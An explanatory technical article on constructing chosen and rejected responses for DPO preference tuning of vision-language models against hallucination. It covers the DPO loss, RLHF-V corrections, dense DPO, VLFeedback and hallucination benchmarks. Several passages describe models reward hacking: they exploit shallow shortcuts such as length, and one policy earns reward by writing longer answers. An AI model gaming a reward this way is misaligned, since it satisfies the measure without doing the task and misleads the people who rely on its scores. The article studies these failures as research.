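# Building rejected responses for vision-language preference tuning

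## What a rejected response does in preference tuning

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Users give it a photograph and ask it to describe the scene, read a clock or count the people at a bus stop. Its answers often contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of answers even from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model.

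Preference tuning, a common remedy for hallucination, trains a model further on pairs of responses to the same image and prompt. Each pair has a chosen response, marked as better, and a rejected response, marked as worse. Tuning makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Most of this work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), and nearly all of it aims to reduce hallucination without making answers less useful.

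Methods differ in how they get the preference pairs. People can correct the model's mistakes, or another AI system can rank several answers. A language model can also edit errors into a good answer, or the model being tuned can answer from a blurred or hidden image, so that it has to guess. DPO applies the same formula to all of these pairs, so what the model learns depends heavily on how the two answers differ.

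### How a vision-language model answers, and why it hallucinates

*Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides a vision-language model into three modules. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors of numbers. A connecting module maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent text. The language model takes the mapped vectors and the prompt and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far.

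No step in this procedure compares the finished sentence with the picture. The word "fork" can become probable because the image vectors carry evidence of a fork, or because text about dining tables often mentions forks.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how strong such habits are. They had four models describe photographs from COCO, a large collection labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object, and counted the objects the models invented. Roughly half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most frequent kinds in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, between 56% and 66% belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with one. Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because common objects come up more often in any caption. Yu and colleagues ran a tighter comparison, keeping the objects the same and changing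 the scene. LLaVA-1.5, an open model widely used in this literature, had a hallucination rate for typical living-room objects of 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% on images of living rooms.

Part of the habit comes from the language model, which learned from text alone before it was attached to a vision encoder (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*). The training captions make it worse, because text crawled from the web often describes things the picture does not show. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote much of the instruction data (the example questions and answers that teach a model to respond to requests) from written annotations of the images. Even routine random cropping can cut an object out of a training image while the caption still names it.

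Another limitation of supervised training on such data is that it raises the probability of the reference text but never marks any statement as wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to this lack of positive and negative feedback, and a rejected response supplies the negative feedback.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that recipe, developers fit a reward model (a model that scores answers) to human comparisons, and then tune the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for this objective already determines the reward:

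$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) depends on the input and not on the answer, so it disappears when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. This leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right]$$

$$m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$$

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

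Here x is the image together with the prompt, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser). The policy π_θ is the model being trained, with parameters θ, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. The positive constant β sets how strongly a given change in probability counts. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The implicit reward r̂(y) of a response y is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, written here as a difference of two logs. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

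Training follows the gradient of this loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

∇_θ denotes the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest, so a training step moves the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Training on the chosen response alone would reinforce everything in it, including wording the model already had right. Subtracting the gradient of the rejected response removes whatever the two gradients share.

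The factor σ(−m) weights each pair's contribution to the gradient. Developers normally start the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so at the first step both log ratios, and therefore m, are zero for every pair. The weight is then one half, whether the rejected response contains a subtle error or is gibberish. Weights begin to differ only as training changes the margins.

| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Growth in the odds of chosen over rejected, at β = 0.5 |
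|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 1 | 0.27 | about 7-fold |
| 2 | 0.12 | about 55-fold |
| 4 | 0.02 | about 3,000-fold |

The last column compares the policy with the reference model at the β Yu and colleagues used. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a shift of about 22,000-fold, so a smaller β lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the weight drops. If the policy shifts toward the rejected response instead, the margin turns negative and the weight rises above one half, reaching 0.73 at a margin of −1.

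A pair's weight depends on the size of its margin, not on what caused it. Suppose the rejected responses in a dataset are all longer than the chosen ones. A policy can widen its margins by making long answers less probable, and once a pair's margin reaches 2, the pair has less than a quarter of its initial weight, even if the policy has learned nothing about the image. Length is then a shortcut, a cue that separates chosen from rejected responses without reference to the image, and models do exploit such cues in practice.

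### One wrong object in a caption

Take a photograph of a dining table with a bowl and a cup on it, next to a window. There is no fork.

- Chosen: "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup beside the window."
- Rejected: "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the window."

A model computes the probability of a sentence as a product of next-token probabilities, so the log-probability is a sum. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin in this form:

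$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t a_t^w - \sum_t a_t^l\right]$$

$$a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. For simplicity, we treat each word of the caption as one token.

The first eight words, "A dining table holds a bowl and a", are the same in both captions and follow the same text. Each therefore adds the same a_t to both sums, and these terms cancel exactly in the margin and the gradient throughout training.

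The captions diverge at the ninth word, which is "cup" in the chosen caption and "fork" in the rejected one. The image and the first eight words are the same in both, so the comparison at that position is only between these two words. The update raises the model's raw score for "cup" and lowers its score for "fork". It does not directly change the score of any other word at that position, although other scores can shift because the words share parameters with these two.

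The final words, "beside the window", are again the same in both captions, but they do not cancel. The model predicts them after "a cup" in the chosen caption and after "a fork" in the rejected one, so their probabilities and gradients differ. The update makes "beside the window" more likely after "a cup" and less likely after "a fork", even though both captions correctly mention the window.

Suppose, for illustration, that training moves the probability of "cup" from 0.30 to 0.45 and that of "fork" from 0.40 to 0.20. The difference in log-ratios at the ninth word is log(1.5) − log(0.5), or 1.10. Suppose also that "beside" moves from 0.20 to 0.22 after "cup" and from 0.20 to 0.18 after "fork", which adds 0.20, and that the probabilities for "the window" don't change. With β at 0.5, the margin is 0.65 and the weight has fallen to 0.34. About 15% of that margin comes from "beside", which is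 unrelated to the error.

This leftover matters more when more text follows the edit. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a condition under which the gradient concentrates on the edited tokens. The condition is nε < √k · δ, where n is the number of shared tokens, ε bounds the gradient difference at each of them, k is the number of edited tokens, and δ is a minimum gradient size. For the caption, with eleven shared words and one edited word, that means 11ε < δ. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *TAB-PO*. They train models to write structured records in which the two versions differ by a few labels, and argue that DPO spreads much of its update over brackets and field names. Both works concern text without images, but the algebra also applies to vision-language tuning. An error near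 the end of a description gives a cleaner signal than the same error in the first sentence, because less shared text follows it.

Cancellation has a limit that is easy to miss. The shared opening drops out of the update, yet its probability can still change, because the parameters that produce "cup" and "fork" also produce the opening. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, approximate the effect of one DPO step on the chosen response as

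$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\lVert\nabla \log \pi_w\rVert^2 - \langle\nabla \log \pi_w, \nabla \log \pi_l\rangle\right)$$

where π_w and π_l are the policy's probabilities of the two responses, C is a positive number that includes the step size, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. If the inner product exceeds the squared length of the chosen gradient, the chosen response becomes less probable. The margin still grows, because the rejected response loses even more.

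Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that the inner product rises as the two responses share more tokens. They also cite earlier work in which the chosen response lost probability when the pairs differed by few edits. The near-identical captions above give the most precise signal about the point where they diverge, but they also carry this risk. DPO can raise the chosen caption's probability relative to the rejected one while both become less likely, and the lost probability goes to other captions that nobody has checked against the image.

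### What else differs between two answers

Few pairs are as tidy as the cup and the fork. Yu and colleagues split the difference Y between a preferred and an inferior answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Y_p is the truly preferred behaviour, such as naming the cup that is there. Y_s is shallow bias, a pattern that correlates with the preferred answers in the data but is unrelated to human judgment, such as more frequent use of certain words. Y_n is random variation in wording. Yu and colleagues argue that fitting Y_s leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a superficial feature. Y_n obscures the useful signal and so raises the number of pairs needed, but it does not mislead the model in any one direction.

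Suppose the rejected caption had been "There is a table with a bowl on it, and next to the bowl lies a fork, close to a bright window." The fork is still the only error, but most of the difference is now wording. On its own, that wordiness is Y_n, but it becomes Y_s if rejected responses throughout the dataset are wordy in the same way, so one cannot tell the two apart from a single pair.

The equation is a way to think about pairs, and nobody computes it. It shows a weakness of standard DPO, whose margin multiplies every token by the same β, so "fork" gets no more emphasis than "bright". Any priority for Y_p has to come from how the pairs are built or from a change to the loss.

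### Who writes the answers, and who decides

Every method has to settle who writes the chosen response, who writes the rejected one, and who or what decides which is better. Amirloo and colleagues distinguish two ways of obtaining the difference between the responses, ranking and construction. In ranking, a person or a judge orders a set of finished answers. A judge is a model that scores or compares answers in place of a human annotator. In construction, someone removes errors from an answer to make a chosen response, or adds errors to make a rejected one. The altered text is called an edited response.

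The table applies these questions to four published datasets and to bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), a method that Amirloo and colleagues propose.

| Source of pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | sampled from LLaVA | sampled from LLaVA | human annotators | ranking |
| VLFeedback | from a pool of 12 models | from the same pool | GPT-4V as judge | ranking |
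| RLHF-V | model's answer after human correction | the answer before correction | the human correction | construction |
| POVID | existing training answer | the same answer with errors added by GPT-4V | assumption that the original is sound | construction |
| BDHS | existing training answer | partly rewritten by the policy with most of the image hidden | the same assumption | construction |

Ranking guarantees only that one answer is better than the other. Both captions of the dining table might mention a fork that isn't there, and one might be chosen because it describes the bowl more fully. DPO would then raise the probability of a caption with a hallucination, at least relative to the rejected one. Yu and colleagues observed that annotators also struggle with long answers that each have strengths and flaws. Two independently written answers differ in much besides accuracy, so Y_n is large.

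Constructing a rejected response by editing the preferred one keeps their wording close and ties the difference to a known change. But the label is correct only if the edit introduces an error. If GPT-4V replaces "cup" with "mug", the pair marks an acceptable caption as wrong. Also, only the rejected responses are edited, so any trace the editing leaves, such as a slightly unnatural phrase, is a candidate for Y_s.

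The source of a rejected response can also affect how much training changes the model's answers. On-policy text is sampled from the model being trained (the policy), while off-policy text comes from a person, another model or an editor. In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both the chosen and rejected responses come from the reference model, so the policy could plausibly give either one. VLFeedback takes most of its responses from other models. An off-policy rejected response may contain an error that the policy would hardly ever make, and making that error even less likely changes the policy's answers little.

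### Measures of hallucination and usefulness

The same benchmarks appear throughout this literature, and several are derived from CHAIR. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced this metric to compare the objects in a caption with those annotators labelled in the image.

| Measure | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Object HalBench | For detailed descriptions of 300 COCO images, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object (response-level rate) and the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated (mention-level rate) |
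| MHumanEval | The share of answers to 146 prompts in which human annotators mark a hallucination, in total and by type (objects, positions, numbers and others) |
| POPE | Accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image, half of them about absent objects |
| MMHal-Bench | GPT-4's rating of answers to 96 image questions against a human reference answer; some studies have people count the hallucinations instead |
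| AMBER | Hallucination and coverage in free descriptions, plus accuracy on yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, all against human annotations |
| LLaVA-Bench | GPT-4's rating of the helpfulness of open-ended answers, compared with reference answers |
| MM-Vet | Performance on questions that need knowledge and visual reasoning, which shows whether tuning has damaged general ability |
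| Object recall | The share of the annotated objects in an image that the model's description mentions |

POPE, by Li and colleagues, picks its absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The last setting, called adversarial, is the hardest test of whether a model assumes an object is present because it usually appears with the others. For the dining table, the question might well be about a fork. POPE remains in use, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), although Yu and colleagues doubt that yes/no questions reflect how a model behaves in long answers. Amirloo and colleagues also found faults in the answer keys and scoring of some of these benchmarks.

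The running example shows why recall should be reported alongside a hallucination rate. COCO has labels for the dining table, the bowl and the cup, but none for windows. The rejected caption names three labelled kinds of object, one of them absent, so its mention-level hallucination rate is one third, and it counts as a hallucinated answer at the response level. Its recall is two thirds because it leaves out the cup. The caption "A dining table" has a hallucination rate of zero at both levels and a recall of one third. A model can score very well on Object HalBench by saying almost nothing, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall to check for lost content.

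## Human correction of the model's own mistakes: RLHF-V

In RLHF-V, annotators make preference pairs by correcting a vision-language model's answers to prompts about images. They check each answer against the image and rewrite only the false segments. The corrected answer becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one.

For the same photograph of the dining table, the model might answer, "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the window." The annotator sees a cup, not a fork, so they change "fork" to "cup" and leave the rest alone. This gives the same pair of nearly identical captions as before, but the model itself made the mistake in the rejected one.

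Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction dataset and some that GPT-4 wrote to request image descriptions. Muffin, which they later tuned, generated the answers. It is an open vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, for a total of roughly 3,700 corrections.

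| Type of error | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% |
| Positions | 20.3% |
| Numbers | 16.5% |
| Attributes | 10.0% |
| Actions | 5.3% |
| Other | 6.8% |

More than half of the corrections concern something other than objects, so benchmarks that only count objects, such as Object HalBench, miss most of what the annotators fixed. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700 examples in the RLHF-V data, but the results below come from the original 1,400.

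### Why correct answers instead of ranking them

The usual alternative is to show people two finished answers and ask which is better. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this to train LLaVA-RLHF in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They sampled answers from their own LLaVA-based model for 10,000 conversations and asked crowdworkers which of two answers had fewer hallucinations. If the two tied, the workers chose the more helpful or less incorrect one. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000.

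Yu and colleagues see two problems with this kind of data. First, rankings of long answers are ambiguous. Suppose one answer invents a fork but reads the clock on the wall correctly, while the other doesn't mention a fork but gets the time wrong. Each has one hallucination, and annotators will disagree about which is worse. Second, even a clear ranking may not help the model much. If both answers misread the clock, ranking one above the other doesn't give the model the correct time.

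The other problem is sparse credit. A ranking is a single label for two whole answers, and it doesn't identify the few words that determined it. The model has to learn which words mattered from many examples, and it can learn the wrong feature.

Sun and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they fitted a reward model to their comparisons and tuned the policy against it with reinforcement learning. The policy learned to get more reward by writing longer answers. GPT-4's rating of its helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its rating on MMHal-Bench, which penalises hallucination, stayed at 1.8. The MMHal-Bench rating rose to 2.1 only after they gave the reward model human-written information about the images, such as captions, and added penalties for wrong answers and for length. Their result shows that a reward model can learn to favour length even when the annotators'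 instructions put accuracy first. They did not use DPO, so it doesn't show that DPO would have failed in the same way on the same comparisons.

When annotators correct a response, they don't have to decide whether an error about a fork is worse than one about a clock, because they fix both. The position of each edit also shows which words were wrong.

### Marking errors without correcting them

People can also mark errors without correcting them. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) built the M-HalDetect dataset this way in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model, generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators then labeled segments of these 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or, as a last resort, unsure. The analysis label was for subjective interpretation, such as a remark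 about the bustle of city life.

This leaves no pair of answers to compare, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss to work on single segments:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta k)\right]$$

$$k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the log of the policy's probability of the segment divided by the reference model's, both given the image, the prompt and the preceding text. Training raises the probability of accurate segments, lowers that of inaccurate ones, and ignores segments with any other label.

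Gunjal and colleagues had people check descriptions of 50 new images. Excluding analysis, the share of accurate words rose from 71% to 83% when the model always picked its most probable next token, and was 75% with random sampling.

A variant that also treated analysis as bad did no better than the untuned model (70%), and considerably worse with random sampling (58%). Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. If training makes that sentence less likely, the description continues, and the model starts adding false details once it runs out of accurate ones.

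In the dining-table caption, this loss would make "fork" less likely after "a bowl and a". But the annotation doesn't contain "cup", so the lost probability could just as well go to "knife". Yu and colleagues criticize M-HalDetect because its annotators show where the model went wrong but not what it should have said. A model can also avoid a marked error by being vague. Gunjal and colleagues found that their tuned model's descriptions became slightly more generic and perhaps less precise, which is consistent with this, although they attributed the change to overfitting.

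| Human feedback | What the annotator does | What the model learns about the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (LLaVA-RLHF) | Picks the better of two answers | That the answer containing it was worse overall |
| Marking (M-HalDetect) | Labels each segment | That "fork" is wrong |
| Correction (RLHF-V) | Rewrites the false segments | That "fork" is wrong and "cup" is right |

### Dense DPO

Standard DPO can train on corrected pairs as they are. Yu and colleagues wanted the corrected words to count for more, so they replaced the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens. They call the result dense DPO:

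$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in U} \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t\in C} \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$$N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

U is the set of tokens in unchanged segments and C is the set in corrected segments. The weight γ is greater than 1, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. The normalising factor N is the total weight, included to keep longer answers from getting higher scores. Both the policy and the reference model use this score, and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

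The caption with the cup has eleven unchanged words and one corrected word, so N is 11 + 5 = 16. "Cup" gets 5/16 of the total weight, or 31%, compared with 1/12, or 8%, if every word counts equally. "Fork" gets the same share in the rejected caption.

With the earlier illustrative probabilities, the difference in log-ratios was 1.10 at the ninth word and 0.20 at "beside". The margin becomes 0.5 × (5 × 1.10 + 0.20)/16, or about 0.18, and "beside" accounts for less than 4% of it instead of 15%. The margin is much smaller than standard DPO's 0.65 because dense DPO divides by N. The pair therefore has a gradient weight of 0.46 instead of 0.34, and the policy can move further from the reference model before training on this pair slows down.

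When a correction changes the length of the answer, the normalising factor gives the unchanged words different weights in the two captions. If the annotator deletes "and a fork" instead of replacing the fork with a cup, the chosen caption has nine unchanged words and N = 9. The rejected caption has the same nine words plus three deleted ones, so N = 9 + 15 = 24. Each word of the shared opening now has a weight of 1/9 in the chosen caption and 1/24 in the rejected one, so the two no longer cancel. Training will therefore raise the probability of "A dining table holds a bowl", which has nothing to do with the error. This is probably harmless here, and might even help to stop the chosen caption from losing probability, but the training signal is less focused on the correction than it appears from the formula.

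### How much hallucination fell, and why

RLHF-V's headline result is a 34.8% relative cut in Muffin's hallucination rate, counting only object errors. On MHumanEval, where human annotators check 146 answers, the share of answers with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with an error of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative cut of about a quarter.

Not all of that came from the preference pairs. Yu and colleagues also tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of image questions with short answers written by people. They tested the steps separately:

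| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| With VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| With corrected pairs and plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| With corrected pairs and dense DPO | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

VQAv2 alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, accounting for half of the total improvement. It helped mostly with numbers, perhaps because it includes counting questions, and did not help with objects or positions. The improvement on those two came from the corrected pairs.

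Dense weighting added little. The gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers out of 146. Dense DPO did better than plain DPO on positions (by six answers) and worse on numbers (by four), with no difference on objects. Differences this small could easily be chance, though Yu and colleagues present them as an advantage of dense DPO. Leaving random cropping out of the image processing mattered more, since the overall rate was 59.6% with cropping. On this evidence, most of the improvement came from the corrections, and ordinary DPO could use them almost as well.

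The improvement looks larger on Object HalBench, where the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. However, Yu and colleagues also found that GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer, so each answer had more chances to include a mistake. The share of object mentions that were invented was almost the same for both models, at 7.5% for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V.

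Yu and colleagues call the tuned model's helpfulness comparable to Muffin's, but the results are mixed. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4's rating of how informative its answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0. The drop in detailed description is the main concern, because a more cautious model would lose points there. Measuring object recall would help settle whether the tuned model is still as useful as Muffin.

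### Corrections compared with rankings

To test whether corrections are more efficient than rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their own data with 2,200 human comparisons about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucination fell faster with the corrected pairs, and 200 of them brought it to about the same rate as the 2,200 comparisons did.

That is a big difference, but the experiment changed more than the type of feedback. The annotators corrected Muffin's own answers, whereas the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons used answers from a different model. Those answers were off-policy for Muffin and may have included errors that Muffin seldom makes. The prompts were different too. A cleaner test would have people rank some of Muffin's answers and correct others, with the same prompts for both. Producing a pair also takes more effort when annotators correct an answer than when they choose between two.

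### Objects that a scene suggests

Yu and colleagues tested whether RLHF-V weakens the model's tendency to name objects because they fit the scene. The earlier comparison of living-room images with all test images was part of this test, which covered the ten most frequent objects in each of four scenes (living room, kitchen, bathroom and street). The table averages the hallucination rates over the four scenes.

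| Model | All images | Images of the scene | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 42% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 28% |
| Qwen-VL | 21.3% | 26.2% | 23% |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 88% |

When the scene suggests the object, hallucination rises by 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and about 5 for the others. Yu and colleagues conclude from these differences that RLHF-V is the most robust to this kind of over-generalisation. But RLHF-V rarely hallucinates these objects, so even a large relative increase is small in percentage points. Relative to its overall rate, its hallucination increases as much as LLaVA-1.5's. The test also leaves out Muffin, so there is no before-and-after comparison.

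In every scene, RLHF-V clearly hallucinates these objects much less often than LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-RLHF and Qwen-VL. It also does better than GPT-4V on living rooms and bathrooms, and about the same on kitchens and streets. It's less clear that the tuning specifically weakened the scene's influence. If corrections had taught the model to check for a fork whenever an image shows a dining table, one would expect the relative increase to shrink as well.

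### What corrections cost and what they leave out

Training takes less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so most of the effort goes into annotation. For each answer, someone has to find every error, work out from the image what is true and write it in. The corrections are also specific to one model's mistakes. Another model may not make the same ones, and Yu and colleagues saw a smaller reduction in hallucination when they used their data to tune LLaVA.

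A more basic limitation is that annotators correct what the answer says and seldom add what it leaves out. If the model describes the photograph as "A dining table", there is nothing false to correct, so the answer produces no pair and the model gets no signal to mention the bowl and the cup. If annotators also tend to remove invented objects instead of replacing them, the chosen responses will be shorter on average, and the model may learn to write less instead of describing the image more accurately.

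Fuller descriptions from a stronger model may not fix this. Yu and colleagues tried supervised training on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. The tuned model named 1.8 times as many objects as before, but its overall hallucination rate on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, and its rate of object errors more than doubled. They argue that the model learned to give more detail than it could perceive. Corrections avoid this by staying close to the model's own output. If a method adds missing content, that content has to be something the model can perceive.

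*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) tries to add content without human annotators. Its procedure breaks an answer into objects, attributes and relations, and labels each one as factual or hallucinated only when two vision-language models independently agree. After correcting the errors, it adds detail to the answer in a separate step.

### Human annotation since 2025

After RLHF-V, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) went back to ranking on a much larger scale in *MM-RLHF*. They selected about 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety, and collected answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, then ranking them and writing down their reasons. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. This work produced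 more than 120,000 preference pairs.

Annotators in this procedure still construct some responses by hand to deal with ties. If all the answers to a question are equally poor, they write a correct one, and if all are equally good, they insert errors into one to make a rejected response.

Unlike correction, ranking lets annotators reward an answer for covering more of the image. The improvements were also broader. Tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family, on this data raised its win rate on a conversation benchmark from 15.2% to 37.2% and cut its average rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.2% to 13.9%.

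Training on 120,000 human-ranked pairs barely changed hallucination. The share of answers with an invented object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%. We can't conclude from this that ranking is worse than correction at reducing hallucination, because the base model, the loss and the source of the answers all differ from those in RLHF-V.

Researchers also still mark errors in responses, mainly to detect and measure hallucination. *HalLoc* (2025) criticises M-HalDetect for labelling long segments that mix accurate and hallucinated words, and for not recording the type of error. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has annotators highlight only the smallest stretch of text that must be edited or deleted to make the answer correct. RLHF-V annotators do much the same, but they also write the replacement.

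Researchers disagree about whether people are needed to make these corrections. Zhang and colleagues argue that models cannot yet judge fine differences between answers, and report that GPT-4o agreed with their annotators on 74% of 170 test pairs. Others already use models to make the corrections. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses LLaVA-1.5 to repair the flawed answers and two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to check the resulting pairs. A pair passes this initial check if either judge approves it, so a bad repair can pass even if one judge rejects it.

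## AI-judged rankings: VLFeedback and RLAIF-V

An AI judge can also replace the annotators entirely and rank finished answers at a small fraction of the cost. VLFeedback collects answers from many models and has GPT-4V give each one an overall rating. RLAIF-V takes all its answers from the model being tuned and has an open model answer a series of yes/no questions about each one.

### VLFeedback: twelve models and one judge

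For *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) collected 80,258 prompts about images. Slightly more than half came from general instruction data that GPT-4 had written. The rest covered text-rich images, medical images, complex reasoning and a few smaller areas. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 12 and had each answer. The pool contained GPT-4V and 11 open models, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat.

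GPT-4V then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. For visual faithfulness, 5 means the answer accurately reflects the image and 1 means it is significantly inaccurate. An answer's overall score is the average of its three ratings. Four answers make six pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen response. Li and colleagues discarded tied pairs.

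*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) extended the dataset to about 82,400 prompts, including some meant to provoke unsafe answers, and reported 399,400 pairs. That is roughly a fifth fewer than the 494,000 or so that six pairs per prompt would give, presumably mostly because of ties. The judging cost $0.004 per prompt, or about $330 in total, roughly a ninth of what LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human comparisons cost.

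Averaging the ratings can make the response with more hallucinations the chosen one. Suppose one model describes the dining table correctly but briefly, and gets 3 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics. Another describes the whole room in detail but mentions a fork that isn't there, and gets 5, 4 and 5. Their overall scores are 4.33 and 4.67, so the description with the fork becomes the chosen response.

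The ethics rating rarely affects the order, because most prompts give a model little opportunity to be offensive. Eleven of the 12 models had an average ethics rating of at least 4.5. When Li and colleagues tuned a model on the full 2024 dataset, its safety scores did not change significantly, but tuning only on the pairs from unsafe prompts raised its average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19.

### What Silkie gained from the ratings

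Li and colleagues tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on VLFeedback with DPO to produce Silkie. To test whether GPT-4V's ratings were useful, they also built two sets of pairs without them. In "longest as best", the longest answer is chosen and a random shorter one is rejected. In "GPT-4V as best", GPT-4V's answer is always chosen.

The table shows the 2023 results. MME is a benchmark with separate scores for perception and cognition. The cognition tasks include mathematics and reading code.

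| Model | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1440.5 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 |
| Longest as best | 1393.8 | 355.4 | 2.59 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4V as best | 1460.9 | 353.6 | 2.81 | 45.9 |
| Silkie | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 |

Only Silkie improved on all four measures, so the ratings contain useful information beyond an answer's length and author. However, its improvement was small on MMHal-Bench, the only one of the four that targets hallucination. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later tested Silkie on other hallucination benchmarks in *RLAIF-V* and found a clearer effect. Silkie's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.1%, compared with 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat, and the share of its MHumanEval answers with any hallucination was 54.1%, compared with 61.0%.

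Both baselines did much worse in the 2024 experiments. The MME perception score fell to 1333.5 with "longest as best" and to 1210.0 with "GPT-4V as best". Li and colleagues attribute the second drop to the tuned model giving detailed answers even when the prompt specified a different format. One would expect this if the model had learned GPT-4V's style as a shortcut.

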